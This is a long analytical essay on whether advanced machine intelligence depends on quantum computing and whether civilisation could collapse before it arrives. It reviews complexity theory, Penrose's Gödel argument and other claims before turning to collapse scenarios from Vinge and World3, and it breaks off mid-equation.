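# Does machine intelligence depend on quantum computing, and could civilisation collapse before it arrives?

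## What the forecast claims and how it can be tested

Advanced machine intelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all mental work. Most forecasts about it give a date. A less common forecast is that building it will take quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum behaviour of matter, and that civilisation may well collapse before anyone manages it. On this view, advanced machine intelligence will arrive late, be built by a civilisation that rises after ours, or never arrive.

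The forecast bundles together claims that need quite different evidence, so it helps to give each a name.

- The necessity claim: advanced machine intelligence is impossible, or hopelessly impractical, without quantum computers.
- The assistance claim, which is weaker: ordinary computers could get there alone, and quantum computers would only make the work faster or cheaper.
- The collapse claim: civilisation collapses before advanced machine intelligence exists.
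- The successor claim: a later civilisation builds it after the collapse.

The claim that machine intelligence needs quantum computing is independent of the claim that civilisation will collapse before such intelligence arrives. The first depends on physics and algorithms, and the second on how weapons, disease, climate and politics affect the world's states and factories this century. Ordinary chips might be enough and civilisation might still fall first, or quantum computers might be essential and arrive in time. Accepting the quantum argument therefore gives no reason to expect a war. Someone who gives each claim even odds and sees no connection between them should put the chance that both are true at one in four.

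The forecast's claims about quantum computing and collapse are linked only by time. If the quantum route to machine intelligence is slower, there are more years in which civilisation could collapse first. The link disappears if useful quantum computers arrive soon.

No published work appears to argue both that machine intelligence depends on quantum computing and that civilisation could collapse before it arrives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) come nearest in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They multiply ten probabilities, including those of inventing the algorithms (60%) and of avoiding derailment by war (70%), pandemic (90%) and severe depression (95%), and arrive at 0.4%. The last three figures multiply to about 60%, which leaves roughly a 40% chance that at least one such disaster delays transformative AGI past 2043 in a world otherwise on track for it. But such a delay is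 much milder than collapse, and they expect the AI to run on transistors, which contradicts the claim that it needs quantum computing. ActorNightly, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, takes a more similar view, writing that human-level AI is about a century off, and only if society sorts itself out and quantum computing proves viable. However, ActorNightly does not predict that either condition will fail.

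### Bits, qubits and measurement

Ordinary computers, including all the chips on which today's AI runs, work with bits, each of which is 0 or 1. The quantum counterpart is the qubit. Any quantum system with two distinct states will serve, such as an atom with two energy levels, and physicists write its condition as

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1.

The weights α and β are called amplitudes, and the weighted combination is called a superposition. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement ends the superposition and leaves the qubit in the state that was measured.

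A qubit differs from a coin hidden under a cup because its amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative and so can cancel. The Hadamard gate, a standard operation, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it once to a qubit in state |0⟩ and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. Applying it twice, with no measurement in between, always gives 0, because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes +½ and −½, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 reinforce each other. A second toss of a coin, by contrast, leaves the result random. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference. Designing a quantum algorithm means arranging the operations so that routes to wrong answers cancel and routes to right ones reinforce each other, and for many problems nobody knows such an arrangement.

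Two qubits have four possible readouts (00, 01, 10 and 11), and describing their joint state takes a number, called an amplitude, for each. Every additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so a full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ of them. Fifty qubits take about a million billion amplitudes, or about 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each, and 300 qubits take more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

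Measuring n qubits yields one string of n bits, and the rest of the information in the quantum state is lost, so we can't conclude that a quantum computer stores and processes exponentially more data than an ordinary one. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites Holevo's bound, a theorem under which no measurement can reliably retrieve more than about n bits from n qubits.

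They also show that the hidden amplitudes are sometimes useful. Suppose Alice holds a list of 2ⁿ numbers, treated as a direction in a very large space, and Bob wants to know only whether that direction lies within a particular subspace or at right angles to it. Alice can give him enough information by sending on the order of n qubits, whereas she would need on the order of 2ⁿ ordinary bits. This saving in communication doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. But the quantum encoding has no advantage if Bob instead wants to know how much two such lists overlap. Any claim of quantum advantage should therefore specify which resource is saved and on which task.

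All this assumes error-free qubits. Real qubits lose their quantum state through contact with their surroundings, which physicists call decoherence, and operations on them fail far more often than operations on transistors. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and using the majority value. This method doesn't work for qubits, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and measuring it destroys it. Quantum error correction instead spreads the state of one qubit over many and measures only comparisons among them, which reveal where an error occurred but nothing about the stored information. The resulting reliable unit is called a logical qubit, and the error-prone devices that make it up are called physical qubits. Depending on the scheme and the error rate, one logical qubit can require anything from a few physical qubits to a thousand or more, so readers can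 infer very little about a machine's capability from the qubit count in a press release alone.

A fault-tolerant quantum computer corrects its errors fast enough to run long calculations. *Mind the gaps* (Eisert and Preskill, 2025) identifies four hurdles between today's noisy devices and fault-tolerant machines big enough for real applications. Engineers must move from reducing the effect of errors to detecting and correcting them, and then from rudimentary to scalable correction. Theorists must replace early heuristics with mature algorithms whose results can be checked. Quantum simulation, the use of quantum machines to model quantum matter, must progress from exploratory runs to a credible advantage. The claim that machine intelligence requires quantum computing depends on a fault-tolerant machine of this size and on an algorithm for it that nobody has yet written down.

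### What each kind of machine can compute, and how fast

An ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can. It can store all the quantum computer's amplitudes and update them step by step or, to save memory, work through the routes to an answer one at a time and add up their contributions. But this may take too long, because the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

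This weakens the claim that machine intelligence requires quantum computing. If thinking is computation of any kind, quantum or otherwise, then an ordinary computer could in principle do it. That leaves only the weaker claim that ordinary computers would be too inefficient to be practical.

Complexity theorists count a method as efficient when its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. They then sort yes-or-no problems into classes:

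- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently and with certainty.
- BPP contains those that an ordinary computer solves efficiently if it may use random numbers and need only be right at least two times in three (repeating the run and taking a majority vote shrinks the error as far as anyone likes).
- BQP contains those that a quantum computer solves efficiently under the same error rule.
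- NP contains those for which an ordinary computer can efficiently check a proposed solution, however hard the solution is to find.

Everything in P is in BPP, and everything in BPP is in BQP. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) adds that BQP lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A proof that quantum computers beat ordinary ones, in the sense that P differs from BQP, would therefore also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which helps explain why such a proof is so hard to find. *Succinct Infinite-Horizon Lyapunov and LQR Value Problems Are BQP-Complete* (November 2026) still treats the difference between BPP and BQP as a conjecture.

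The best-known evidence for the conjecture is factoring, the task of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Peter Shor found an efficient quantum method in the 1990s. Nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers, despite decades of effort. Huang and colleagues point out that the financial incentives to find one are enormous, since much of the world's encryption depends on factoring being hard.

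NP is where popular accounts most often go wrong. Many problems in scheduling, planning and design are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, and a machine that "tries every answer at once" would make short work of them. Quantum computers are not such machines. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) reports the general expectation that the hardest problems in NP have no efficient quantum algorithm, partly because they seem to lack the kind of structure that interference can exploit. The standard quantum method for blind search, Grover's algorithm, cuts N trials to about √N. For a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices that means 2⁵⁰ steps where there were 2¹⁰⁰, a huge saving that still grows exponentially as the puzzle grows. The limit is "a belief, not a theorem", in the words of *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to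 the P vs. NP Problem* (2025). Still, it undercuts one tempting argument for the necessity claim. If some part of intelligence looks out of reach because it is NP-hard, a quantum computer is probably no way out. (People don't solve such problems exactly either.)

Beliefs about ordinary computers can also turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog (Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*). The hypothesis concerned 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, and held that any method must take time exponential in n. The model's algorithm takes time roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly but is still far from polynomial, and Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer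 science?*, rightly notes that it does not make P equal to NP. The algorithm is also no help on a real computer. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the proof's own parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any memory could hold. A theoretical limit on ordinary machines can thus be refuted without changing what any of them can do, so an argument about whether AI is practical has to consider actual input sizes and computing resources.

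Large quantum computers may never work. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* lists Oded Goldreich, Leonid Levin and Gil Kalai among the prominent computer scientists critical of the idea that anyone can build them. If these critics and the necessity claim are both right, advanced machine intelligence will never arrive, whether or not civilisation collapses.

### Where the thresholds lie

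Forecasters mean different things by human-level AI, so some apparent disagreements about dates are disagreements about what counts as human-level. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour. This is much more demanding than advanced machine intelligence, which requires neither robots nor low prices. Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 experts from 2011 onwards, asked about AI roughly as good as humans, "perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. This is less demanding than advanced machine intelligence, because plenty of mental work falls outside those four fields.

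AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) records that Kruel told his experts, when answering his question, to assume favourable political and economic development and no global catastrophe that halts progress. The 20 who answered with full figures gave median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Because these forecasts depend on that assumption, they provide no evidence for or against the collapse claim. Quoting the 2035 figure as an unconditional prediction treats the chance of catastrophe as zero.

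Collapse here means the loss, across most of the world and for at least a generation, of the states, industry and trade that sustain advanced technology. Even a severe recession doesn't qualify, because the factories, universities and governments are still there when demand returns. The failure of a single state or region doesn't qualify either. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, and chip-making continued elsewhere. A war over Taiwan is harder to classify. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that it would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. That could set AI back by years, but it would count as collapse only if the damage spread well beyond one industry and lasted decades. Extinction is a separate outcome, because it leaves no people to build a successor civilisation. Estimates of extinction risk and collapse risk are therefore not interchangeable.

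### What would count against each claim

The claim that machine intelligence needs quantum computing would be false if a system on ordinary chips did nearly all mental work as well as skilled people, at a price somebody could pay. The claim needs to include a price above which a system counts as "impractical", because otherwise a defender can always dismiss a successful system as too expensive.

Weaker evidence can arrive earlier if the claim's defenders state a limit on how far ordinary computers can improve. A deep-learning researcher posting as tim_dettmers, who holds that human-level AI is "physically impossible with classical computers", gives one in an undated comment, which says that about a hundredfold more capability is realistic and anything beyond that is wishful thinking. The comment doesn't give a unit for capability, which weakens the test. Even so, if ordinary systems pass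 a hundredfold gain on any sensible measure and keep improving, this argument that quantum computing is necessary has failed, whether or not they have reached the threshold. The shortcomings of present AI are much weaker evidence that quantum computing is necessary, because an ordinary computer may fail at a task only because nobody has found the right algorithm. Supporting necessity would require a task that is essential to intelligence, that a quantum computer performs efficiently, and that no ordinary machine can even approximate with a practical amount of computation.

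The assistance claim would be wrong if large fault-tolerant quantum computers existed and ordinary methods still matched them on every task that matters to AI, once the resources needed to load the data and read out the answer are counted. It would also be wrong if some task essential to AI required quantum computers, in which case the necessity claim would be right.

The collapse claim is false if advanced machine intelligence arrives before civilisation collapses, even if a collapse follows ten years later. Until then, the evidence concerns the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a collapse given that none has happened yet. We learn almost nothing about this rate from one year without a collapse, because at a hazard rate of 1% a year, any given year has a 99% chance of passing without one. We would learn more from a worldwide disaster from which industry recovered within a few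 years, since it would show how much damage civilisation can withstand.

Nobody can test the successor claim directly unless civilisation collapses first. Indirect evidence would have to show that survivors could not rebuild, for instance because they lacked the fuel, metals or knowledge to make chips again. If the successors built advanced machine intelligence on ordinary chips, they would prove the successor claim true but disprove the necessity claim, which is part of the same forecast.

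## The case that machine intelligence needs quantum computing

Few people have ever argued that machine intelligence needs quantum computing. Later writers sometimes trace the claim to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), but he mentions quantum computing only once, in a note about the longer term, and qualifies it with "maybe". He predicts that computers will match the brain's raw processing power within the first quarter of the 21st century. He also calls it implausible that the brain relies on quantum effects for high-level thought, and assumes for the rest of the essay that it doesn't.

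In 2013 Chris Hallquist asked the readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* He had heard the claim only from "interested amateurs", never from an academic. Neither he nor most of the people who replied believed it. One joked that people who understand neither quantum mechanics nor consciousness conclude that one must involve the other. But the replies also named two serious thinkers linked to the idea, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher David Pearce.

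Since then the idea has gained supporters in the quantum computing industry. Peter Chapman, then chief executive of the quantum computer maker IonQ, told GeekWire in 2019 that "you need a quantum computer to solve strong AI". In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) predict that the two technologies will merge. Maria Spiropulu is a physicist at Caltech who co-founded a quantum networking company, and Hartmut Neven founded and leads Google's quantum computing lab. All three have a commercial or professional stake in quantum hardware, which is a reason to judge their arguments on their merits rather than defer to their positions.

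### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The most ambitious argument is that minds do something no algorithm can. Penrose made it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The argument starts from formal systems, which are sets of axioms together with rules that a computer could apply to derive theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. For any consistent system F that can handle basic arithmetic, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a statement G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". F cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

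Any program that prints out mathematical truths corresponds to some formal system, so Gödel's limit applies to programs too. Penrose's simple argument then runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method by which mathematicians can establish truths.
2. Mathematicians trust their methods for good reason, so they can see that F is sound.
3. A sound system is consistent, so they can see that G(F) is true.
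4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.

Nothing here depends on which F we pick, so Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding isn't computation at all.

Most critics reject step 2. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. Such a simulation has no short list of axioms that anyone could check. We might be running a sound program and be unable to tell from examining it that it is sound. So the argument shows only that mathematicians don't use an algorithm they can know to be sound, a much weaker conclusion that Chalmers accepts.

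Penrose (1996), replying to Chalmers and eight other critics, grants that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could hunt and cooperate, and he finds it hard to see why it would have given them an algorithm that can handle advanced set theory. He also does not think AI researchers could build such an algorithm without understanding it, since they would know the training procedure even if they could not read the finished network. I don't find either argument against machine intelligence compelling. A general reasoning ability that is useful for hunting can also work on set theory, and researchers can know how they trained a network without knowing whether everything it outputs is true.

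Penrose has a subtler argument that avoids step 2. Suppose I am F. I trust my own reasoning, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". Therefore G(F′) is true. I reached that conclusion using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains, so F′ should be able to prove G(F′) too. But it cannot, so I am not F.

Chalmers thought this version free of the obvious flaws in the earlier ones. He objects that the contradiction appears even without mentioning F. It arises for any thinker, computer or not, that can do arithmetic, follows simple inferences, knows what it believes, and is certain that it never believes a contradiction. A standard construction yields a sentence G that is true exactly when the thinker does not believe G. If the thinker believed G, it would know that it did, but it would also conclude from G that it didn't,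 which is a contradiction. The thinker can follow this reasoning too. Because it is certain that it never believes contradictions, it concludes that it does not believe G. That is what G states, so the thinker now believes G and has contradicted itself.

The trouble in the derivation comes from the thinker's certainty that it is consistent, and Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but "cannot know unassailably" that we are. The derivation never assumes that the thinker is a program, so Penrose was wrong to blame the assumption that the mind is a formal system.

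Penrose responds by considering only statements of the form "this computation never stops", and says that a thinker can consistently trust its own verdicts on those. The sentence G is not of that form, so the thinker never has to give a verdict on it. This rescues the idea of a self-trusting thinker, but it may not rescue the argument. The argument also needs the statements "I am F" and "F is sound", and neither is of that form. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that formalising Penrose's reasoning takes notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability themselves, and such notions are prone to paradox. Koellner built a system that has them, and in it he could prove Gödel's own more cautious conclusion that either no machine captures the mind or there are mathematical questions that nobody can ever settle.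 A believer in machine intelligence can accept the second option.

Several prominent logicians and philosophers reject arguments of this kind. Raatikainen, himself a critic, lists Hilary Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro.

The history of mathematics gives Penrose little support here. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built his theory of sets on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent. Penrose replies that mathematicians correct such errors in time, and that if our reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding would come crashing to the ground". But science can do without certainty if its methods are reliable and open to correction. The standard for AI is lower still, because advanced machine intelligence only has to match skilled people, who make mistakes. A program that proves theorems as well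 as a good mathematician, and makes errors as often, would meet that standard.

Suppose, though, that Penrose is right. His argument still does not lead to a quantum computer. Anything a quantum computer can calculate, an ordinary one can calculate too, if slowly, so if understanding is beyond every algorithm it is beyond quantum algorithms as well. Penrose's own requirements are more extreme than that. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Logicians sometimes imagine an "oracle" that answers this question by magic, and Penrose says that his argument would rule out a mind equipped with such an oracle, and one with a stronger oracle that answers the same question about machines with the first, and so on a long way up. A commenter in Hallquist's thread worked out what this means for engineers: on Penrose's view AI might need "a quantum-gravitational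 hypercomputer, not just a quantum computer". (A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that computes what no ordinary computer ever could.)

Nobody knows how to build the kind of machine Penrose's argument calls for, or whether physics allows it. Penrose is relying on a future theory of how quantum superpositions collapse, a process he thinks involves gravity and occurs inside brain cells. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* quotes him as saying that "we need a major revolution" in physics to accommodate consciousness. His argument would support the part of the forecast in which machine intelligence arrives late or never. It would also mean that the quantum computers companies are now building are not the kind of machine that intelligence requires.

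### Consciousness is not competence

Pearce instead invokes quantum physics to solve what philosophers call the binding problem. When you watch a red ball roll across a floor, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion, yet you see one ball in one scene. In comments in Hallquist's thread that appear to be his own, Pearce asks why a brain made of separate cells isn't just "mind dust", with a little experience in each neuron but no single mind. He thinks the cells must share a single quantum state, and that ordinary digital computers "are (and will remain) insentient zombies".

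Physicists who doubt that the brain uses quantum states say that its warmth and wetness destroy them in well under a trillionth of a second. To his credit, Pearce predicts that when instruments can observe the brain on that timescale, they will find quantum states whose structure matches the objects a person is experiencing, whereas his critics must expect noise. No such instrument existed when he wrote.

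Neven's proposal is also about consciousness. As Spiropulu and Neven summarise it, a moment of consciousness occurs whenever a quantum state enters a superposition of two or more configurations, and free choice happens at the same moment. They suggest testing this by linking a person's brain to a quantum computer to see whether the person's experience expands. They also mention unpublished results on anaesthetic gases. If the proposal is right, they write, only AI with quantum hardware could extend human consciousness beyond its biological origins. But superpositions are everywhere in ordinary matter, including the silicon in a laptop, so the proposal must need a further condition, not given in the summary, to distinguish a brain from a chip.

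Chalmers had a more general worry about theories of this sort. People turn to quantum physics because they can't see why computation should produce experience, but it is just as hard to see why a quantum process in a cell should.

We can leave all of this open, because whether a machine has advanced intelligence depends on what it can do. A program that diagnoses illnesses, drafts contracts and proves theorems as well as skilled people counts as advanced machine intelligence, whether or not it feels anything. Pearce partly concedes this when he asks who cares, "computationally speaking", whether a chess computer is a unified subject of experience. He also holds that ordinary methods can model a microscopic worm well enough, although he thinks it has no unified experience either.

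Pearce suggests that binding helps to explain the evolutionary success of animals over the past 540 million years. If so, a machine without it might lack an ability as well as conscious experience. But the useful part of binding is keeping track of which colour goes with which shape, and ordinary vision software does that whenever it correctly labels a red car and a blue bus in the same photograph. To support the necessity claim, Pearce would have to name a task that unconscious machines cannot do. If he is right about consciousness but names no such task, the result would be AI that does nearly all mental work on ordinary chips and experiences nothing. The necessity claim would then be false, although the AI's lack of experience would matter a great deal morally.

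### Brain chemistry, energy and cost

Chapman's argument is about competence, since by strong AI he means a machine that can understand or learn any intellectual task that a person can. In a 2020 interview with VentureBeat, he said that researchers had long treated the brain as an electrical computer and had tried to copy it with networks of artificial neurons, "with very limited success". He said that the brain is electrochemical, and that ordinary computers can't simulate the chemistry inside a neuron. Even with Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip power, he said "they won't next year or even after a million years". He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that nature isn't classical, and concluded that strong AI probably isn't either.

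The million-year figure is correct on one reading, because no ordinary computer will ever track the exact quantum state of a neuron. Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes to track, so doubling a computer's power lets it track only one more qubit. A doubling every two years for a million years would add 500,000 qubits, far fewer than the number of atoms in a single synapse.

Chapman's argument works only if thought depends on details of the brain's chemistry that no approximation captures, and that claim needs evidence from brains. Weather forecasters predict storms without following individual air molecules, because most of what the molecules do makes no difference to the storm. In 1998 Bostrom guessed that brains could be simplified in a similar way, with simple standardised elements replacing neurons in a simulation, and put the computing power required at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷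 operations a second. Hallquist, trying to build the best case he could for a view he didn't hold, also pointed to the difficulty of simulating quantum chemistry, but he too thought that approximations would probably be enough.

Even then it would apply only to machines that copy the brain. Chapman thought there was no other way because he believed artificial neural networks had a poor record, which was already a strange claim in 2020. Today's most capable AI systems are artificial neural networks running on ordinary chips. In the same interview, he said he hadn't spent enough time on the question to know whether quantum computers would help with machine learning, the branch of AI that has since made most of the progress.

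He has a commercial interest, since IonQ sells access to quantum computers and raised $55 million from investors in the autumn before the interview. But he says he wanted to build strong AI long before he joined the company, and that this was one of his reasons for joining.

A more practical version of the argument concerns money and electricity. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that generating one image takes about 10 watt-hours, roughly a phone charge, and that training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours, or ten hours' output from a nuclear power station. They suggest that quantum computers might reduce this energy use, because a quantum state can hold a lot of training data compactly.

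These figures don't show a hard limit. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity costs $1 million, which a leading AI company can easily afford. Larger models cost more, and growth can't go on for ever, but rising costs alone don't establish the necessity claim. One would also have to show that ordinary hardware becomes unaffordable before it reaches human-level performance, that quantum hardware would be cheaper for the same work, and that better algorithms or better ordinary chips couldn't close the gap. The hundredfold limit proposed by tim_dettmers was an attempt to show the first of these, which Spiropulu and Neven don't try to do. They make a cautious version of the assistance claim. They write that quantum resources "may one day" curb the cost of training, and their most striking example needs a large quantum memory that they describe as still aspirational.

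Forecasts of hardware limits have a mixed record. Bostrom expected then-current silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007, but added that computing had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Spiropulu and Neven recount that when individual processors began improving more slowly, engineers ran huge numbers of them in parallel.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics clearly permits intelligence that uses little energy. A defender of the claim that machine intelligence needs quantum computing can answer that the brain does this by quantum means, but the argument about energy then depends on the argument about biology.

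### The richest operations that physics allows

Spiropulu and Neven end with a broader argument that the laws of physics determine what any computer can do, because information has to be stored in some arrangement of matter. Quantum physics allows more operations than the 0-or-1 logic of ordinary chips, so they conclude that the most advanced AI will "eventually leverage the richest computational framework allowed by physics". They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by its hundredth anniversary, which is 2056 if we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field got its name.

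This is a reasonable prediction about where AI ends up. If large quantum computers exist and do some jobs better, somebody will connect AI to them. My only quibble is with "richest", because engineers use only the operations that are worth the trouble, not every one that physics permits. Spiropulu and Neven themselves write that nobody knows yet whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning matter in practice.

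But the necessity claim is about the first AI to match skilled people, not the best possible AI, and the essay's examples show the difference. According to the essay, an ordinary supercomputer would take trillions of years to factor a 2,048-bit number, while a quantum computer would take hours. No human can do it either, so a machine that couldn't do it could still match people at nearly all mental work. The essay also calls it plausible that an AI with quantum hardware would one day beat an AI without it at chess and Go. That may be right, but ordinary computers beat the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016.

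Simulating molecules and materials is a better example, because scientists need it and ordinary computers struggle with it. But a chemist who needs such a simulation sends the job to a machine, and an AI running on ordinary chips could send it to a quantum computer in the same way. We wouldn't say that the AI's intelligence depended on the quantum computer, just as we wouldn't say that the chemist's did.

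Spiropulu and Neven also report that Google's AlphaQubit, a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum processor, made fewer mistakes than the best methods designed by people. They expect AI to help design and tune quantum chips and inspect them in the factory. So for now, quantum computing depends on ordinary AI more than the reverse, and even if the two merge in the 2050s, advanced machine intelligence could have arrived decades earlier.

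### Is learning to be intelligent too hard?

Hallquist mentioned in 2013 that he had once jokingly asked on Twitter where he could find the sophisticated critics who said that AI was NP-complete, meaning among the hardest problems in NP. Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a similar claim in earnest in 2024. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argued that building human-level AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for anyone ever to finish.

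Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions, with as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, whose behaviour matches a person's noticeably more often than chance. They proved that an efficient general method for this task would also give an efficient method for NP-hard problems. Since almost nobody expects such a method to exist, they conclude that the engineer's task is hopeless, and that real engineers, with worse data, are in an even worse position.

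They were not arguing for quantum computers, and a task being too hard for ordinary machines does not mean that quantum computers could do it. NP-hard problems are probably beyond quantum computers too, and the square-root saving from Grover's algorithm would not make a hopeless task feasible.

I doubt we can learn much about AI from the theorem. It concerns a method that must work for every possible source of examples, including sources with no pattern that a learner could exploit. Human behaviour is only one source, and it is full of patterns. Problems that are very hard in the worst case are often manageable in the cases people care about. Before he joined IonQ, Chapman ran the engineering of Amazon Prime, and he described to GeekWire how its servers checked delivery options for 14 million items across 850 warehouses in one second. Those were ordinary servers, although he offered the task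 as an example of the kind of optimisation problem that quantum computers should be good at.

The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that machine intelligence needs quantum computing. If it applies to real learning, quantum computers can't overcome the difficulty either, and if it doesn't, it gives no reason to think ordinary computers are inadequate. For the claim to hold, intelligence must depend on a problem that is too hard for ordinary computers but not for quantum ones. A commenter in Hallquist's thread remarked that it would be "pretty odd" for intelligence to fall in that gap. The best-known problems thought to lie there are factoring and the simulation of quantum matter, and people are bad at both.

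### An argument that proves too much

Opponents of the necessity claim can overreach too. One philosophical argument is meant to show that quantum technology cannot bring about superintelligence at all. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is well above the threshold for advanced machine intelligence. On this argument, superintelligence depends on an explosion of computing power, which would require computers to solve problems that no algorithm can solve (hypercomputation) and to solve the hardest problems in NP efficiently. Quantum computers can't do the first and probably can't do the second, so on this argument they can't contribute to superintelligence.

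The argument is right about quantum computers but wrong about superintelligence, because nothing in the definition of superintelligence requires breaking either of the barriers it invokes. One barrier is that no computer can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Einstein couldn't do this either, and a machine could be a far better physicist than Einstein without being able to do it. The other barrier is the set of physical limits on how much information a given volume can hold. Those limits apply to brains as much as to computers, and they leave plenty of room above the human level.

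A more practical version of the argument is stronger. Quantum methods can speed up some of the calculations in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, but most of the known methods reduce the number of steps only to about its square root. A learner also often has to wait for the results of its actions. A robot learning to walk, for example, has to make each attempt in real time, however fast it computes. This is a good reason to expect modest gains, although programs that practise in a simulation wait much less.

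There is no evidence that intelligence needs quantum effects, so we have no reason to believe that machine intelligence depends on quantum computing. Quantum computers might still help in modest ways, such as by making training cheaper.

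## The case that civilisation collapses first

Advanced machine intelligence may not need quantum computers, but it needs a civilisation that can make chips and power them. Several writers have argued that industrial civilisation is heading for collapse. Most of them were not writing about AI, so readers have to infer what their arguments would mean for it.

### Vinge's futures without a Singularity

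Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, connected the two subjects in a 2007 talk about the long-term future, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. By the Singularity he means the point at which we create, or become, beings that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which is a higher bar than advanced machine intelligence.

In Vinge's account, AI fails before any collapse, because nobody works out how to write the software. Bigger and bigger software projects fail, some so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Customers stop paying for faster hardware that no program can exploit, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research that depends on better computers then stagnates too. Vinge calls these years the Age of Failed Dreams and imagines elderly nerds in 2040 wondering what happened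 to the Singularity.

The extra time is dangerous because environmental and resource problems remain, and Vinge thinks they could push rival states back into mutually assured destruction, a standoff in which each side has enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. He thinks we have forgotten how narrowly we escaped nuclear war between 1970 and 1990, when the superpowers could have fired tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without any political trigger.

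He sketches three futures from there. In "A Return to MADness" that war happens in a single afternoon, and the survivors gradually die out. In "The Golden Age" the population settles at about three billion educated people, and a long peace follows. In "The Wheel of Time" disasters repeatedly bring civilisation down, and it recovers each time. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, reports that Vinge thought the Wheel of Time the most probable of the three. In his own notes he calls it much more plausible than the Golden Age, but doesn't rank it against nuclear war.

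Vinge bases his Wheel of Time scenario on the view that nature is violent, our own technology can be worse, and even the best planning will sometimes fail over thousands of years. After a collapse, the most useful people might be archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover old programs. Vinge admits that we know almost nothing about how deep or long such collapses would be, because we have only one civilisation to observe. He proposes self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as a remedy.

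Vinge's Wheel of Time resembles the successor claim, since each recovery would give people another chance to build AI. But it gives no reason to expect a collapse before AI arrives. Vinge assumed that AI would fail so that he could explore what else might happen, and he still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. His Age of Failed Dreams has not happened so far. AI developers have found ways to use all the computing power they can get, and demand for the fastest chips has grown.

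### How growth overshoots in World3

The best-known argument that industrial civilisation will run into limits comes from World3, a computer model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. Meadows, Randers and Meadows (1972) used it in *The Limits to Growth* to simulate population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) counts 12 interacting quantities in the model, with delays between causes and effects.

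Two feedback loops drive exponential growth in World3 until something outside them interferes. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and factories produce the machinery for more factories.

A simplified version of the industrial part shows how resource depletion interferes. The yearly change in industrial capital K is

ΔK = s(1 − f)K/v − dK.

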